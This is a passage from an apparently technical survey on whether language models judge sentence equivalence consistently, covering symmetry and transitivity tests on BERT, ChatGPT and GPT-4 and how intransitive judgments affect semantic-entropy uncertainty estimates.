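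- The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence sums p log(p/q) over the labels. If the probability of "paraphrase" is 0.9 in one order and 0.3 in the other, it is about 0.79.
- The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence compares p and q with their average m and takes the mean of the two KL divergences. In the same example it is about 0.21.

KL is asymmetric, and swapping p and q in the example raises it to 1.03, while JS stays the same. KL and JS are both close to zero when the probabilities are 0.009 and 0.003, unlike the loss of Li and colleagues.

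| BERT model | Quora: same label in both orders | PAWS: same label | MRPC: same label | Accuracy on Quora, PAWS and MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 96.6% | 96.0% | 91.1% | 89.5%, 91.1%, 78.3% |
| KL penalty | 99.3% | 98.1% | 97.7% | 87.1%, 88.0%, 73.0% |
| JS penalty | 98.9% | 98.1% | 96.9% | 89.7%, 90.5%, 76.6% |

The model without a penalty had also trained on every pair in both orders, yet it changed its label on 3.4% of the Quora pairs when they were reversed, close to the 3.70% that Chen and colleagues found before adding reversed pairs. The two experiments used different mixtures of training data, so this doesn't refute the halving, but it suggests that adding reversed pairs alone doesn't reliably fix the problem.

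Kumar and Joshi report no significant loss of accuracy, but this is doubtful for the KL penalty, which lowered accuracy on Quora by 2.4 points. The Quora test set has 36,384 pairs, so the sampling error of an accuracy near 90% is only about 0.16 points. The JS penalty looks better, with nearly the same consistency and little or no loss of accuracy on Quora and PAWS.

The penalty did more harm when Kumar and Joshi trained the same networks further on tasks where order matters. On QNLI, a task derived from questions and passages, BERT's accuracy was 87.9% without the earlier penalty, 71.2% after the KL penalty and 74.5% after the JS penalty. On RTE, a collection of entailment pairs, it fell from 63.0% to about chance level. The penalty did not harm accuracy on judging whether a film review is positive, a task with only one input sentence. Kumar and Joshi advise against the penalty for any model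 that will later have to judge entailment.

They also examined 30 paraphrase pairs from each dataset that BERT had labelled differently in the two orders. In the Quora and MRPC examples, the two sentences often differed in detail. Minervini and Riedel had noticed something similar in their NLI results. Inconsistency was often related to sentence length, and the network tended to predict entailment between a longer sentence and a shorter one. Pairs that differ in detail lie between paraphrase and one-way entailment, which may be why order affects their labels. The JS penalty corrected 26 of the 30 pairs from Quora, 26 from MRPC and 23 from PAWS.

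A much simpler method is to run the model in both orders and average the scores. Kumar and Joshi object that this only masks the model's mistakes. A pair that scores 0.9 in one order and 0.3 in the other gets 0.6 whichever sentence comes first, and anyone who sees only the average will not know that the two runs disagreed. This objection matters less for getting a usable answer than for studying the model. Averaging guarantees symmetry without retraining, though it requires running the model twice. A divergence penalty does not guarantee that the answer both orders agree on is correct.

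### Transitivity of word relations without an answer key

None of these repairs for paraphrase classifiers addressed transitivity. Manino, Rozanova and colleagues (2022), in *Systematicity, Compositionality and Transitivity of Deep NLP Models*, tested it on single words using metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering. The tester needs to know only how the outputs for related inputs should fit together, not the right output for any input. An unlabelled list of 100 words therefore yields 970,200 test cases, one for each ordered triple of different words.

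They took a multilingual model trained to recognise relations between words and tested it on synonymy (sameness of meaning) and hypernymy (the relation of a general term to a more specific one, as "animal" is to "dog"). Hypernymy is transitive but not symmetric. They drew random triples of words and kept those where the model predicted the relation between the first and second words and between the second and third. They then checked whether it also predicted the relation between the first and third.

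| Language | Synonymy: transitivity violated | Hypernymy: transitivity violated |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80.9% | 72.3% |
| German | 76.0% | 71.3% |
| Chinese | 61.0% | 60.6% |
| Italian | 65.9% | 74.1% |

Manino and colleagues conclude that the model does not treat these relations as transitive. The figures are much higher than any Li and colleagues found for BERT, but few random words are synonyms, so many of the triples probably passed the filter only because of wrong "yes" answers. The earlier noise calculation showed that an error rate of 5% can produce a conditional rate of 95% in this situation.

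Words can also have several senses. "Hard" can mean "difficult" or "firm", but "difficult" does not mean "firm", so a model can break transitivity with three defensible answers. To separate such cases and the wrong "yes" answers from real failures to carry a relation over, a tester would have to know which of the first two answers were right. That requires an answer key, which the method does not use.

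## 2022 to 2024: ChatGPT and GPT-4 asked whether two sentences mean the same

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers could ask a model whether two sentences mean the same without first training a classifier. The first broad test of this kind reused a benchmark built for the older classifiers.

### The BECEL benchmark

Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *BECEL*, brought together tests that earlier papers had run separately. They define consistency as the ability to make decisions that do not contradict the model's own belief, meaning whatever it considers true. BECEL has 19 test sets, made from seven existing datasets, for five types of consistency. Two of them are symmetry and transitivity, and the others are:

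- Semantic: the answer stays the same when a text is reworded.
- Negational: the answer changes when a sentence is replaced with its opposite.
- Additive: two texts with the same label keep it when joined, as two negative film reviews should.

The symmetry items are existing pairs in reverse order. Every pair in MRPC (the news sentences from the previous section) qualifies, as does every pair in WiC (Word-in-Context), where the task is to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Jang and colleagues took only contradictions from SNLI. They also took pairs labelled "not entailment" from RTE, which is a more doubtful choice.

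To test transitivity in WiC, they combined pairs that share a sentence. If both pairs are labelled "same", the remaining pair is also "same". If one is "same" and the other "different", the remaining pair is "different". If both are "different", the remaining pair could be either, so they created no item for it.

SNLI was harder, because its pairs share a premise and not a hypothesis. For a premise P with hypotheses H and Z, Jang and colleagues used two rules:

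- If P entails H and P contradicts Z, then H contradicts Z.
- If P is neutral to H and P contradicts Z, then H does not entail Z.

Only the second rule is valid. The first fails, for example, with "John is in Berlin", which entails "John is in Germany" and contradicts "John is in Munich", although John can be in both Germany and Munich. Jang and colleagues noticed that the rules failed for some items, so they showed each item to three annotators and kept it if at least two agreed with the rule. This probably removed most of the wrong labels. But labels from the first rule now depend on the annotators' judgment rather than on logic, so a model that gets one wrong has not necessarily contradicted itself.

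Jang and colleagues tested 14 models that had been fine-tuned (trained further) on each task. On MRPC, the models changed between 3.7% and 14.5% of their answers when the sentences were swapped, and the larger version of a model was often no more consistent than the smaller one. Five people who answered 30 questions each changed one of their 150 answers, or 0.7%.

### Swapping the sentences

In *Consistency Analysis of ChatGPT*, Jang and Lukasiewicz (2023) tested the 24 May 2023 version of ChatGPT and the 20 July version of GPT-4 on BECEL's questions. They used two sets of prompts, one from the research group EleutherAI and one from earlier work by Wei and colleagues. The question for MRPC is "Do both sentences mean the same thing?" in the EleutherAI set and "Do they have the same meaning?" in the Wei set. To limit their use of OpenAI's service, they sampled 200 items from each test set with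 more than 1,000 items, including all the symmetry and transitivity sets. They corrected the few wrongly formatted answers by hand.

They report a plain rate and a conditioned rate. The plain rate is the share of all sampled items on which the model is inconsistent, while the conditioned rate counts only items that the model answered correctly in their original form. The reason for the conditioned rate is clearest for negation. Suppose a model wrongly judges that two equivalent sentences differ in meaning. If one of them is then negated, "different" is the correct answer, and it would be odd to call the model inconsistent for giving it. The conditional rate of Li and colleagues is a different measure, which depends on the model's own answers whether or not they are correct. The transitivity figures count only triples for which the model judged the first two pairs correctly.

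| Model and prompt | MRPC: answers changed by swapping | WiC: answers changed by swapping | WiC: transitivity violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, EleutherAI | 13.0% | 20.0% | 12.3% |
| ChatGPT, Wei | 14.5% | 23.5% | 14.9% |
| ChatGPT, EleutherAI with two examples | 31.0% | 39.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4, EleutherAI | 11.0% | 6.5% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4, Wei | 9.0% | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| Fine-tuned T5-large | 4.2% | 6.3% | 45.3% |

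T5-large, an older and much smaller model, can't be fairly compared with ChatGPT on MRPC, where it looks about three times as symmetric. Jang and colleagues took the symmetry pairs for MRPC, WiC and RTE from the training sets, so T5-large had already seen the same pairs, in one order, with the correct answers. A better comparison is the BERT classifier of Chen and colleagues, which changed 8.46% of its labels on MRPC pairs it had not trained on. With 200 items, a rate of 13.0% has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so chance could explain both the gap between ChatGPT and BERT and the two-point gap between ChatGPT and GPT-4.

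If a model's errors in the two orders were independent, it would change 2e(1 − e) of its answers, where e is its error rate. Independent errors would therefore produce ChatGPT's rate of 13.0% if it were wrong 7% of the time, and GPT-4's 11.0% if it were wrong about 6% of the time. ChatGPT was probably wrong far more often. *Can ChatGPT Understand Too?* (2023) tested an earlier version and found that it did poorly on MRPC. On pairs that differ in meaning, its accuracy was up to 47 points below that of a fine-tuned BERT. Even at the 84% accuracy of Chen and colleagues' BERT, independent errors would change 27% of the answers. ChatGPT's rate of 13.0% therefore suggests that it made most of its mistakes in both orders. A tendency to answer "yes" would have this effect, because the model would wrongly accept the same pair in both orders.

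The two measures for WiC support the same conclusion. ChatGPT changed 40 of its 200 answers, and its conditioned rate was 25.8%. At most 40 correct answers changed, so it answered at most 155 pairs correctly in the original order and got at least 45 (22.5%) wrong. If errors at that rate were independent between the two orders, 35% of the answers would change, but only 20% did.

Each comparison uses only one answer per order, so some of the changes may be run-to-run variation rather than order effects.

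### The pizza example

One MRPC pair describes a man's request to the police. In the first sentence, he asks in the evening for six pepperoni pizzas and two six-packs of soft drinks, which officers deliver. In the second, he asks for six pizzas and soda, which police deliver. The dataset labels the pair "equivalent".

When the detailed sentence came first, ChatGPT answered yes and explained that the second sentence was a simplified version of the first, with "pizzas" referring to the pepperoni pizzas and "soda" to the soft drinks. When the plain sentence came first, it answered no and explained that the type of pizza and the specific drinks were different. It treated the same missing details as harmless shortening in one order and as a difference in meaning in the other. Either standard is defensible, but whichever is used, the order of the sentences should not change the answer. Under the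 stricter standard, mutual entailment, the correct answer is no, because a request for six pizzas need not be for pepperoni.

The answers are consistent with ChatGPT judging whether the second sentence follows from the first, since the detailed sentence entails the plain one but not the reverse. Another of Jang and Lukasiewicz's examples doesn't fit this explanation. In one sentence a diocese reaches a $15 million settlement, and in the other the same settlement is "for an undisclosed sum". ChatGPT answered "not equivalent" when the sentence with the amount came first and "equivalent" when it came second. Confusion with entailment may explain some order effects, but two examples are too few to tell how many.

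The explanations are weak evidence about why the answers changed. In both orders, ChatGPT wrote its yes or no before its explanation, so the explanation cannot have led to the answer. Jang and Lukasiewicz examined only a few explanations and did not measure how often the explanations conflict.

### "Not entailed" is not symmetric

The models changed their answers most often on RTE when the two sentences were swapped. With the EleutherAI prompt, ChatGPT changed 45.0% of its answers and GPT-4 changed 54.5%. But RTE tests entailment, which is not symmetric, so a changed answer can be correct, even when the test is restricted to pairs labelled "not entailment". For example, "An animal runs" does not entail "A dog runs", but "A dog runs" does entail "An animal runs".

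Wang and colleagues made a similar assumption about neutral pairs in their swapping test. They argue that exceptions such as "I bought books" and "I bought 5 books" are uncommon, because swapping reduced accuracy by similar amounts on neutral and contradiction pairs. But for five of their six models, one reduction was about twice the other, so their results give little support to this argument.

Jang and colleagues had a better reason for using these pairs. They say that the premise in RTE is always more specific than the hypothesis. A sentence can entail another only if it is at least as specific, so if they are right, no hypothesis in RTE entails its premise, and "not entailed" is correct in both orders. Their claim is plausible for most pairs, since a typical RTE premise is longer and more detailed than its hypothesis. But it is a strong claim to make about all 1,241 pairs, and they describe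 human checks only for other parts of BECEL.

ChatGPT's two rates limit how much any faulty pairs could matter. It changed 90 of 200 answers, and its conditioned rate was 19.7%. Let n be the number of pairs it answered correctly in the original order. Then 0.197n of the changes come from those pairs, and the remaining 90 − 0.197n come from the 200 − n pairs it got wrong. There cannot be more changes than pairs, so

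90 − 0.197n ≤ 200 − n,

which gives n ≤ 137. At most 27 of the 90 changes therefore started from a correct "not entailed". Only these could be cases like the animal and the dog, where both answers are right.

In the other 63 or more, ChatGPT wrongly judged that the hypothesis followed from the premise, then correctly judged that the premise did not follow from the hypothesis. Those two answers are consistent, because one sentence can entail another without being entailed by it. The first answer is an error of fact or reasoning, but the plain rate counts the pair as a failure of symmetry. By the same calculation, at least 85 of GPT-4's 109 changes are of this kind.

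The prompt may have caused many of these errors. The EleutherAI version gives the premise, then the hypothesis, then the question "True or False?" One premise gives the German, French and Italian abbreviations for a railway company, and its hypothesis is that the French railway company is called SNCF. The hypothesis is true, but the premise does not establish it. "True" is therefore a reasonable answer to the question, though the answer key counts it as wrong. In the Wei prompt, the question is whether the reader can conclude the hypothesis from the paragraph. With that prompt, GPT-4's rate fell from 54.5% to 17.0%. ChatGPT's rate was 45.5%, almost the same as before, so the wording cannot be the whole explanation.

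SNLI is a sounder test because it uses only contradictions, which must be symmetric. ChatGPT changed 5.0% of its answers with the EleutherAI prompt and GPT-4 changed 2.0%, while T5-large changed 8.3%. These pairs did not come from T5-large's training data. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 often failed to distinguish neutral pairs from contradictions with this prompt, so Jang and Lukasiewicz merged the two labels. Neither model is therefore penalized for changing from contradiction to neutral, which was the most common symmetry failure in BERT's caption test.

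### Transitivity of word senses

In one WiC example, ChatGPT judged that "strike" has the same meaning in "Strike a medal" and "Strike coins", but a different meaning in "Strike coins" and "A bullet struck him". Both answers are correct, and together they imply that the meaning also differs between "Strike a medal" and "A bullet struck him". ChatGPT judged that the meaning in that pair was the same, so exactly one of its three answers was "different", which violates transitivity.

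The measure counts only triples where the first two answers are correct, so a violation occurs exactly when the third is wrong. This makes the result hard to distinguish from ordinary accuracy. If errors are independent, the expected violation rate is the error rate on the third pair. Unlike the conditional rate described earlier, this rate doesn't depend on how many of the tested items are equivalent.

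T5-large's 45.3% is close to the 50% expected from random guessing, and all 14 fine-tuned models had rates between 45.3% and 53.1%. Here too the first two pairs came from the training set, while the third was new. T5-large's F-score on WiC was 84.6% for training pairs and 70.3% for other pairs, which suggests that it had partly memorised the training pairs. A model that has memorised the labels of the first two pairs can answer both correctly without comparing meanings, but those labels don't help it with the third. The 45.3% is therefore better evidence that T5-large had learned little about word senses in general than that it violated transitivity.

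Jang and colleagues tested whether WiC's small training set, about 6,000 pairs, caused its high rate of transitivity violations. They trained two versions of another model, Electra, on an SNLI sample of the same size. The rate of violations on SNLI rose from 2.5% to 3.3% for the larger version and from 3.3% to 10.0% for the smaller one, still far below the rates for WiC. They conclude that the task matters more than the amount of data. But the SNLI test items did not come from the training set, so the experiment could not detect an effect of memorised pairs.

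ChatGPT's 12.3% for transitivity is below the 22.5% minimum error rate calculated above for its WiC answers. Its judgments may support each other to some extent. The lower rate may also arise because requiring two correct answers favours words whose senses are easy to tell apart, and ChatGPT is more likely to judge the third pair correctly for those words too. This selection also weakens Jang and Lukasiewicz's observation that ChatGPT handles transitivity better than symmetry, although symmetry is simpler, because even the conditioned symmetry rate requires only one correct answer. For GPT-4, the conditioned symmetry rate on WiC was 4.1%, close to its 3.6% for transitivity.

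### Examples, prompts and a larger model

Jang and Lukasiewicz found that putting two solved examples in the prompt, a common way to improve a model's accuracy, made ChatGPT much less consistent. Its symmetry violations rose from 13.0% to 31.0% on MRPC and from 20.0% to 39.5% on WiC, and its transitivity violations on WiC more than doubled. In several cases, it also changed its answer when the two examples swapped places.

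The choice of prompt mattered less. They found no statistically significant difference between the two sets of prompts for ChatGPT, and for GPT-4 the only significant difference was in RTE symmetry. They add that an improvement from a new prompt would itself be an inconsistency, because prompts that mean the same should get the same answers. That argument holds for the two MRPC questions but not for RTE, where "True or False?" and "can we conclude" are different questions.

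They found no discernible improvement from ChatGPT to GPT-4 in 20 of 26 comparisons (77%) across all types of consistency. They concluded that larger models were unlikely to be a fundamental solution, and that collecting more data and retraining would be too costly. They based this 2023 judgment on two models, and their own results on symmetry were more encouraging. GPT-4 violated symmetry less often than ChatGPT on both MRPC and WiC with either prompt, and the improvement on WiC was significant with both prompts. On MRPC with the Wei prompt, the rate fell from 14.5% to 9.0%, but with 200 items per model, a difference of about six points is needed for significance. The lack of a discernible improvement is therefore weak evidence that there was none. Tests from 2025 and 2026 provide more direct evidence about later models.

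### Instruction tuning

Chat models differ from earlier language models in training as well as size. One difference is instruction tuning, which is further training on example instructions paired with suitable responses. In *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024) compared Meta's LLaMA-7b with ten versions tuned on different sets of instructions. They expected tuning to improve consistency because such sets express the same task in many wordings, which might make a model less sensitive to wording. For the BECEL tests, they then fine-tuned every model on each task, so these results describe classifiers rather than chatbots answering a question.

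Their main finding is that tuning improved consistency in almost all cases. On BECEL, this finding covers paraphrase and negation. Average consistency under paraphrase was 84.7% for LLaMA-7b and between 84.8% and 89.4% for the tuned models. For negation, it was 42.3% before tuning and between 42.8% and 51.9% after. The symmetry results, given in their appendix, are much less favourable.

| Dataset | LLaMA-7b: same answer in both orders | Tuned models: same answer in both orders | Tuned models better than LLaMA-7b |
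|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 87.7% | 83.5% to 88.4% | 2 of 10 |
| WiC | 88.3% | 84.6% to 88.6% | 1 of 10 |
| SNLI | 73.7% | 70.2% to 85.4% | 6 of 10 |
| RTE | 73.1% | 66.2% to 78.9% | 4 of 10 |

On MRPC and WiC, where symmetry must hold, tuning usually made the models slightly worse. The average decrease was about 1.8 points on each, small enough that chance differences between training runs could explain part of it. Learning that many wordings can express one task may not teach a model that the order of two sentences does not matter.

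Symmetry can also fall when a model improves. Fierro and colleagues compared T5-XL with its instruction-tuned version, Flan-T5-XL. The share of answers that stayed the same when the two sentences were swapped fell from 92.6% to 88.6% on both MRPC and WiC, while accuracy rose from 73.7% to 83.8% on MRPC and from 58.5% to 67.9% on WiC. When one sentence of an equivalent MRPC pair was replaced with its opposite, T5-XL changed its answer only 5.9% of the time, compared with 79.3% for Flan-T5-XL. T5-XL's high symmetry may therefore come largely from giving the same answer to almost every pair.

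## From 2023: grouping answers by meaning

The tests described so far look for violations in order to learn about a model. In semantic entropy, a method for spotting answers that a model has probably got wrong, violations also affect the result. The method sorts answers into groups by meaning, and only an equivalence relation guarantees that there is one correct way to sort them. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty*. It has three steps:

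1. Sample several answers to the same question from the model, typically ten.
2. Put answers that mean the same into one group.
3. Measure how widely the answers spread over the groups.

The measure in the third step is the entropy

SE = −Σ p(C) ln p(C),

where the sum runs over the groups and p(C) is the total probability of the answers in group C. If the model's probabilities are unavailable, p(C) can be the share of the sampled answers that fall in the group. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The entropy is zero if all the answers are in one group and ln 10, or 2.30 nats, if ten equally likely answers all differ.

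Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) and "London" (0.1). Counting these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33, because most of the original entropy came from differences in wording.

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a language model with 30 billion parameters. On TriviaQA questions, the ten answers fell into 3.89 groups on average when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. The AUROC was 0.83. This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

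### Entailment in both directions

Kuhn and colleagues use DeBERTa, an NLI classifier related to BERT, to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. They put the question in front of each answer because "Paris" alone is not a statement and entails nothing. Two answers match only if the classifier labels the pair "entailment" in both orders.

The judgment is symmetric by construction, because swapping X and Y in the condition "X entails Y and Y entails X" only swaps its two halves. A symmetry test on the matches would therefore find no violations, however bad the classifier was. Order effects in the classifier still matter, because two equivalent answers count as different if they get "entailment" in only one order.

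The two-way rule guarantees neither reflexivity nor transitivity. A classifier can fail to judge that a sentence entails itself, as some of the 2018 networks did. Real entailment and real mutual entailment are transitive, but a classifier's labels may not be. For example, a model asked when a bridge opened might answer "in the early 1930s" (A), "around 1933" (B) and "in the mid-1930s" (C). A lenient classifier could match A with B and B with C, but not A with C.

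Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their relation is slightly "soft", because it sometimes matches answers that are not quite equivalent, and that the groups might depend on the order of the comparisons. They say this causes no noticeable problem in practice, since the equivalences usually looked clear-cut when they inspected the outputs.

### The same answers in a different order

The order of the answers matters because the algorithm takes a shortcut. The first answer starts a group. The algorithm compares each later answer only with the first member of each existing group, and if none match, the answer starts a new group. We assume that an answer that matches several groups joins the earliest. Kuhn and colleagues justify the shortcut by the transitivity of semantic equivalence, but their classifier's judgments can be intransitive.

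If the bridge answers arrive in the order A, B, C, B matches A and joins its group. C does not match A, and the algorithm never compares it with B, so C starts a second group. The shares are 2/3 and 1/3, and the entropy is

−(2/3) ln(2/3) − (1/3) ln(1/3) = 0.64 nats.

In the order B, A, C, both later answers match B, so there is one group and the entropy is zero. The entropy is zero for the two orders that start with B and 0.64 for the other four, even though the answers and the classifier's judgments don't change.

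This calculation weights each group by its share of the answers, as McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) do in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. The original estimator of Kuhn and colleagues averages −ln p(C) over the groups with equal weight, which would give 0.75 instead of 0.64. Both methods give zero when B comes first.

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of order in *Functional Entropy*, which applies the method to computer programs. Their judge, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, decides whether two programs would give the same output for every valid input. They used 100 problems in each of four combinations of programming language and model. They shuffled each problem's ten sampled programs ten times and computed three scores after each shuffle. Scores from different shuffles correlated above 0.82 in all 12 settings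 and above 0.94 in ten of them.

This is less reassuring than it seems, because one of the three scores involves no grouping, so only eight of the 12 settings test the effect of order. The algorithm also starts with an extra program, which stays first when the others are shuffled. In the bridge example, the result depends only on which answer comes first, so a test that kept the first answer fixed would have missed the effect.

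Other grouping rules don't depend on an arbitrary order. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a procedure that takes the answers in order of probability and compares each with the most probable member of every group. The result is repeatable, but the paper notes that the procedure still assumes equivalence is transitive within a group.

*HEDGE* (2025), which applies the idea to questions about images, instead merges any answers that a chain of matches connects. The bridge answers then form one group in every order, but a single wrong match can join two large groups. Suppose five answers have one meaning, five have another, and the only error is one match between the two sets. The correct entropy is 0.69. Merging by chains puts all ten answers in one group and gives an entropy of zero. Comparing only with first members gives the correct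 groups unless one of the two wrongly matched answers comes first among the ten, which happens in a fifth of all orders. Even then, only one answer is misplaced, and the entropy is 0.67.

Liu uses all the judgments at once. His method treats the answers as points in a network, links every matching pair, and applies spectral clustering, which looks for groups with many links within them and few between them. He proves that the resulting entropy approaches the correct value as the number of answers, n, grows, with an error roughly proportional to 1/n if the groups are of similar size. The proof assumes that errors on different pairs are independent, so it does not cover a judge that regularly misreads one kind of answer. It also assumes that the number of groups is known, although there are methods for estimating it. Because the guarantee is about large samples, it is of limited help with only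 ten answers.

### How often the groups are wrong

The claim that softness causes no noticeable problem is based on inspection, not on a count of broken triples. Kuhn and colleagues did check the classifier against 300 human labels for each of two datasets. It was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and about 95% of the time on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. But even a 7.3% error rate, if the errors were independent, would break transitivity in 19% of triples of equivalent answers. Real errors probably cluster on difficult questions, so the true rate of broken triples could be well below 19%. When Kuhn and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to 1.5, many CoQA answers became nonsensical, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 61%.

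Later checks have found similar or somewhat higher error rates. McCabe and colleagues had a person sort answers from GPT-4o-mini by meaning, with 100 answers to each of 131 questions. Groups based on a classifier's judgments of two-way entailment agreed with the person's on 85% of pairs when the answers had several meanings, and on 89% when they all had the same meaning. Agreement was lower, at 84% and 80%, when GPT-4o-mini judged entailment instead.

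Grouping errors include both false splits and false merges. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that an audit by Claude 4.5, with human review, found the groups 94% accurate. Most of the errors were false splits, typically between differently worded admissions of ignorance. *Anchor and Check* (2026) reports an audit of 200 pairs merged by a small NLI model, of which 8% were clearly wrong. The audit covered only merged pairs, so it could not detect false splits. On TriviaQA and NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google searches, grouping by entailment also predicted errors slightly worse than checking whether the short answers were identical strings, lowering the AUROC by 1.1 to 2.6 points.

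Differences in length cause many of the false splits. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, collected 1,000 pairs of correct answers in which one was much longer than the other, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." NLI classifiers gave these pairs an average score of 0.29, when equivalent answers should score close to 1. Pairs of a full sentence and a bare name averaged 0.27. *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (2024) had already argued that requiring entailment in both directions creates more groups than necessary, and proposed assigning answers to groups by probability instead.

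The NLI classifiers failed in the opposite way on computer programs. Bouchard and colleagues found that for over 80% of the Python and SQL problems, the classifiers put all the sampled programs into one group, whether or not the programs did the same thing. A judge that matches every pair satisfies reflexivity, symmetry and transitivity, but its groups can't be used to measure uncertainty.

Gemini did much better as a judge of programs. Bouchard and colleagues ran the Python programs and found that in 96% of the groups with more than one member, all members gave the same outputs on the test inputs. Gemini more often erred by separating programs whose outputs agreed, which affected 10% to 18% of them. That range is an upper limit, because programs that agree on every test can still differ on other inputs.

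### Should sameness of meaning be transitive?

One response to these failures is that the standard is wrong. Sameness of meaning in ordinary language may be a matter of degree, and a chain of small rewordings can end far from its start:

- The plan failed.
- The plan was not a success.
- The plan was not a complete success.
- The plan was a partial success.

Many readers would accept each step as a fair paraphrase, but few would accept the last sentence as a paraphrase of the first. On this view, "means the same as" fails to be transitive for the same reason as "is roughly as tall as". (Ties between options that are too close to rank raise the same problem.)

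Symmetry is open to a similar objection. The psychologist Amos Tversky found in *Features of Similarity* (1977) that people's similarity judgments are asymmetric. They rated North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea. Tversky also questioned whether similarity is transitive. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to the Soviet Union because of their politics, but Jamaica and the Soviet Union had little in common. If people judge similarity this way, it seems unreasonable to call a language model incoherent for doing the same.

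The objection is sound for similarity, and some failures on questions about "the same meaning" are excusable because those questions leave the standard open. But the objection does not apply to questions about truth value. If three statements are precise, each is either true or false, so sameness of truth value is transitive, as shown earlier. A chain of small steps can lead from "water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea-level pressure" to a statement with a different truth value only if one of the steps changes the truth value, and answering "yes" at that step is an error. The objection also does not apply to questions about meaning when the tester defines sameness of meaning as mutual entailment, at least for statements precise enough to have definite entailments.

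Vagueness also explains only failures in borderline cases, such as whether "around 1933" and "in the early 1930s" agree. As answers to the same question, "Paris" and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris" clearly mean the same thing. The length errors that Hoche and colleagues found are therefore plain mistakes about meaning.

For semantic entropy, however, the objection matters in practice even where it means the judge is not at fault. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), which classifies uncertainty methods by their assumptions, says that grouping makes the strongest assumption about how answers relate, namely that the relation is yes-or-no, symmetric and transitive. If sameness of meaning comes in degrees, forcing answers into groups discards information.

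### Graded similarity instead of groups

Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, proposed a measure that needs no groups. Semantic entropy treats "apple" and "granny smith" as no closer than "apple" and "house", whereas their method, KLE, gives partial credit for related answers. The version that worked best has four steps:

1. Give each pair of answers a weight between 0 and 2. Each of the two orders adds 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction.
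2. Put the weights in a matrix W and compute L = D − W, where D is a diagonal matrix that holds the total weight of each answer's links.
3. Compute the heat kernel K = e^(−tL). Its entries describe how much heat would reach one answer if it started at another and flowed along the links for a time t. Heat can pass from A to C through B even if A and C have no link.
4. Scale K so that its diagonal entries are equal and sum to 1, find its eigenvalues λ (which then also sum to 1), and compute −Σ λ ln λ.

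The table applies both methods to three answers, with t = 0.3 and every failure to match counted as a contradiction in both orders.

| Judgments | Semantic entropy, first-member rule | KLE |
|---|---|---|
| All three match | 0 | 0.73 |
| A matches B and B matches C, but A does not match C | 0 or 0.64, depending on order | 0.90 |
| Only A and B match | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| None match | 1.10 | 1.10 |

KLE gives the intransitive case a value between those for full agreement and a clean split, and that value is the same whatever the order of the answers. KLE's values do not start at zero, but this does not matter if the score is used only to rank answers by uncertainty. Nikitin and colleagues also prove that KLE generalises semantic entropy, because for any grouping, some choice of similarities makes KLE exactly equal to the semantic entropy.

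The comparison covered 12 models and five datasets. For Llama 2 70B Chat, KLE had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy on all five datasets. KLE's values ranged from 0.71 to 0.87, and semantic entropy's from 0.62 to 0.77. For Falcon 40B Instruct, KLE was higher on four datasets. Some of these gaps are no larger than the standard errors, which range from 0.01 to 0.04.

McCabe and colleagues later ranked eleven uncertainty scores by how well they flagged wrong answers from five models. KLE and a graded count of meanings based on entailment probabilities both came in the top three, while semantic entropy came between seventh and eleventh. But predictive entropy, which ignores meaning, came third or fourth, so hard groups are unlikely to be the whole reason for semantic entropy's low rank. McCabe and colleagues also found that ten samples often miss some of the meanings a model could produce,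 so semantic entropy tends to come out too low.

Graded methods could do better either because meaning really comes in degrees, as Nikitin and colleagues suggest, or because partial credit reduces the effect of the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier wrongly labels two equivalent answers neutral in both orders, semantic entropy can separate them completely, while KLE still gives the pair half the full weight.

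An experiment by Hoche and colleagues helps to separate these explanations because it changed only the judge in each method. They sampled answers from Llama 3.1 8B and had another language model mark them as correct or incorrect. They then trained a network to give similar vectors to two correct answers to the same question, and dissimilar vectors to a correct and an incorrect one. The table gives the average AUROC over 18 combinations of other models and datasets.

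| Method | NLI classifier as judge | Trained network as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (hard groups) | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| KLE (graded similarity) | 0.677 | 0.756 |

Moving from hard groups to graded similarity gains 0.067 with the NLI classifier but only 0.030 with the better judge, less than half as much. Keeping the hard groups and changing only the judge gains 0.116. Most of the apparent problem with grouping was therefore a problem with the judgments of individual pairs, though the remaining 0.030 may partly reflect real differences of degree.

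The better judge can also break transitivity, as in the earlier example of the cats, dogs and mice, because Hoche and colleagues count two answers as a match if the cosine similarity of their vectors is above 0.5. Semantic entropy with this judge can therefore still depend on the order of the answers, but it predicts errors better because the judge makes fewer mistakes about which answers agree.

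## From 2023: drawing conclusions from equivalences that are given

In the tests described so far, the model itself judges which statements agree. Researchers have also tested whether a model draws the right conclusions from equivalences it is given, such as A = C from "A = B" and "B = C". This ability is separate from judging agreement consistently. A program that answers "yes" only when two statements are identical letter for letter satisfies all three axioms, but it can't use an equivalence it is given. Another program could draw every valid conclusion by merging two groups of statements whenever it is given an equivalence between them, without judging for itself whether any statements agree.

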